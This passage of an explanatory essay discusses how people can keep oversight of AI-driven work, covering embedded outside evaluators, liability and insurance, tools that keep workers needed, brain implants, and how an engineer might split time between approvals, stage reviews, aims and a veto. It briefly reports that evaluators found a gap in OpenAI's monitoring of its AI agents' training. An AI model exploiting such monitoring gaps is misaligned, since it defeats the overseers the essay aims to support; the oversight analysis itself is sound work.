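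Inspectors who work inside companies could help with both kinds of check. Arms control offers a precedent. After the Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1987 to abolish a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and the Soviets sent inspectors to a plant in Utah. AI companies have begun to allow something similar voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR employees would get access much like that of Anthropic's own staff. In November OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with METR and three other organisations.

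These evaluators could preserve some outside understanding of how AI companies do their research. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents and found that it didn't cover one important kind of training. In response, OpenAI now monitors that training for its most capable models. The arrangement places little burden on the companies apart from the risk of leaks, but a handful of people can't follow thousands of agents. Both companies can also redact what evaluators publish, and the evaluators can't stop anything themselves.

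In *Mandatory open-sourcing*, a blog post from August 2025, Togelius also proposes a law requiring companies to publish any model that costs more than, say, a million dollars to train. Competitors could use the model at once, so companies would profit little from being first and have less reason to drop safeguards. He accepts that criminals could use the models too, but thinks the risk would not be very different from today's, because open models are only months behind closed ones. The proposal has a gap, because a company could keep a model secret, use it only for research in its own laboratory, and sell products the model designed, such as batteries.

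### Making companies pay for unchecked work

Governments could let companies decide how many people they need but make them pay when unchecked work causes harm. The battery company skipped a check costing 200 because it would bear only 100, a tenth of the expected damage of 1,000. If the law made the company bear more than a fifth, the check would be worth buying.

Liability would therefore keep people in development by giving companies a financial reason to employ those who can tell good work from bad. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, it raises the verification budget. If the battery company's budget rose from 100 to 250, its engineers could check cell designs in addition to test data and software. The companies that checked most cheaply could also offer the best guarantees, so customers might start to choose AI services based on who would pay if something went wrong.

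A small company could cause more damage than it could pay for. Catalini and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who runs commercial AI agents above a certain level of autonomy to buy insurance or set money aside in proportion to the possible harm. Insurers can price this coverage only if they know how often AI fails, so governments would first have to require standard incident reports and records that auditors can examine. Catalini and colleagues also want legal protection for companies whose systems are easy to oversee, undergo independent audits, and have a reliable way to undo mistakes.

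Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the worst harms. Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. American insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a serious accident, so in 1957 Congress limited what operators would have to pay. The limit got the plants built, but it also meant that operators didn't bear the full cost of a disaster. A similar cap for AI would weaken liability for the most serious harms. Catalini and colleagues also expect liability to favour a few firms rich enough to guarantee AI's work, which would concentrate power over technology.

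The EU will soon make part of this change through its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. The directive makes companies liable for defective software, including AI, even if they weren't negligent. It covers injury, damage to other property and lost data, so it would apply if a defective battery burned down a house but not if the battery only ran out early in a power cut.

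Under liability rules, people are also just one of several ways to prevent harm. If an AI checker caught more faults than the engineer did, an insurer would prefer the AI and might charge extra for keeping the engineer. Courts can compensate only for damage that someone can identify, so nobody could sue on the grounds that the public no longer understood how batteries worked.

### Technology that keeps people needed

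Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, want to preserve people's economic value. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they warn that companies and governments could come to depend on AI for revenue, as some states depend on oil, but Drago and Laine place more hope in developing different technology.

One proposal is to first protect the world against AI-assisted attacks, for example with better defences against computer intrusion and engineered diseases. This would save lives and weaken the case for putting all powerful AI under the control of one company or government. Developers would then spread AI widely, starting with tools that make people more productive and moving on to AI that serves individual users. Finally, societies would make their institutions more democratic while most people still had some leverage. If this worked, AI would do much of the production, but production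 would still depend on ordinary people, so they would keep their bargaining power and practical knowledge.

Drago and Laine also describe the economic pressure working against their proposals. They imagine an AI system that does an employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. If she costs $50,000 a year, keeping her and giving her the AI costs $60,000, so she has to add at least $50,000 of value to what the AI could do alone. In their scenario she can't, because keeping people in the loop slows the system down and makes the results worse. Companies stop hiring juniors, then dismiss the ones they have, and then dismiss increasingly senior employees until a few firms have no human employees.

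Tools that assist people can keep those people necessary only if they contribute something that AI can't provide for less money. Drago and Laine suggest long-range planning, taste and local knowledge as possibilities. With a good AI assistant, a fitter who installs home batteries might draw on his conversations with customers to design a version for houses with frequent power cuts, and start his own business. But if the manufacturer's AI recorded every visit he made, it could soon learn what he knew.

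Governments could help by taxing automation or subsidising tools that assist people, though some production would then cost more than under full automation. AI that served individual users could also preserve their influence by negotiating, investing or inventing for them. That would make them owners and customers more than workers, with the weaknesses of those roles. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is working on such AI, but there is little evidence yet that this kind of AI can keep people economically necessary.

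### Enhancing human abilities

If people could think faster or remember more, they might keep up without slowing AI down. Catalini and colleagues consider this the only lasting way for people to stay in charge. Their methods include simulated practice and better displays, such as ones that show an engineer only what has changed in a design. They want governments to provide such tools to everyone, like schooling, because otherwise the people who could afford them might form a permanent elite.

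Brain–computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain to a machine, are the most ambitious version. So far their main use is to restore lost abilities. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with ALS, a disease that paralyses the muscles, whose speech had become hard to understand. Surgeons put 256 electrodes in his brain, and a computer turned his attempts to speak into words. It got about 97% of them right from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and he could hold conversations at roughly 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. A year earlier, another research group had reached 62 words a minute, but with about a quarter of the words wrong. By September 2025 the company Neuralink had given implants to 12 people with severe paralysis, who used them mainly to control computers by thought.

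These are remarkable results for people who could barely communicate, but they don't make anyone better at judging a battery design. The safety engineer has 72 seconds for each software change and needs perhaps one of them to press a button. An implant that sent her decision straight to the computer would save only that second, because she needs the rest for reading and thinking. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people's deliberate behaviour, from typing to playing video games, reflects only about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in vastly more. A faster connection won't remove that limit if it lies in how the brain thinks.

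Drugs haven't done much better. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy people three stimulants that some students and professionals use to improve concentration, and had them choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. People on the drugs tried harder and took longer, but the quality of their effort fell.

Future implants might do much more, and AI could speed up their development. But developers would have to show that brain surgery was safe enough for healthy people, which would take years of trials while AI kept improving. If the implants worked, employers might expect people to have them, and staying in the loop could require an operation many people don't want. Better displays and training are less exciting, but companies can use them now and people can switch them off.

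### Where to spend scarce attention

Most of these proposals do not specify what people should decide. The table shows very different ways an engineer could spend 2,000 working hours a year. The numbers of decisions are illustrative.

| What she does | Decisions a year | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every software change | 100,000 | 72 seconds |
| Approves each important stage of a project | 50 | 40 hours |
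| Chooses the aims of projects | 10 | 200 hours |
| Holds a veto | Hardly any | As long as the emergency allows |

A reviewer who must approve every change spends all her time on approvals and still has too little time for each one. The AI also has to wait for her thousands of times, unless changes can queue while other work continues.

Choosing aims takes fewer interruptions and has a large effect on what AI produces. It also requires less technical knowledge than judging a cell design, so people outside the company could take part. A battery developer could spend 200 hours talking to households before deciding what kind of battery to develop, and might learn that they wanted it for power cuts. But she can't foresee everything, and if she forgot to tell the AI about power cuts, she would need another chance to notice the omission before the factory had made a million batteries.

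Approving stages would give her that chance. Approval works best just before steps that are expensive or impossible to reverse, such as starting mass production or using a new model to build its successor. In 40 hours she could take a prototype home, switch off the electricity and find out that the prototype lasted only 12 hours. Inspectors could also check whether production started before she signed. But she has to understand the product well enough to know what to try, and the schedule puts pressure on her to say yes.

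A veto has almost no downside while nobody uses it, which may be why it appeals to lawmakers. The "stop" button in Article 14 is a veto, and so is much of what Burnham means by control. But a veto only works if someone notices that it is needed and people can bear to have the system stopped. If a town gets its electricity from an AI-run grid that nobody else can operate, the person with the button will hesitate to press it.

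She would probably do best to spend most of her year on aims and irreversible stages, and to leave individual changes to AI checkers and random samples. She would still need the veto for whatever those missed. Vetoes tend to weaken when nobody uses them. Queen Anne was the last British monarch to refuse a bill that Parliament had passed, in 1708, and a king who tried it now would cause a constitutional crisis. The battery company could keep its veto usable by switching off the AI and running the plant by hand for one day a year. Even if the workers produced nothing that day, the company would lose less than 0.3% of its annual output.
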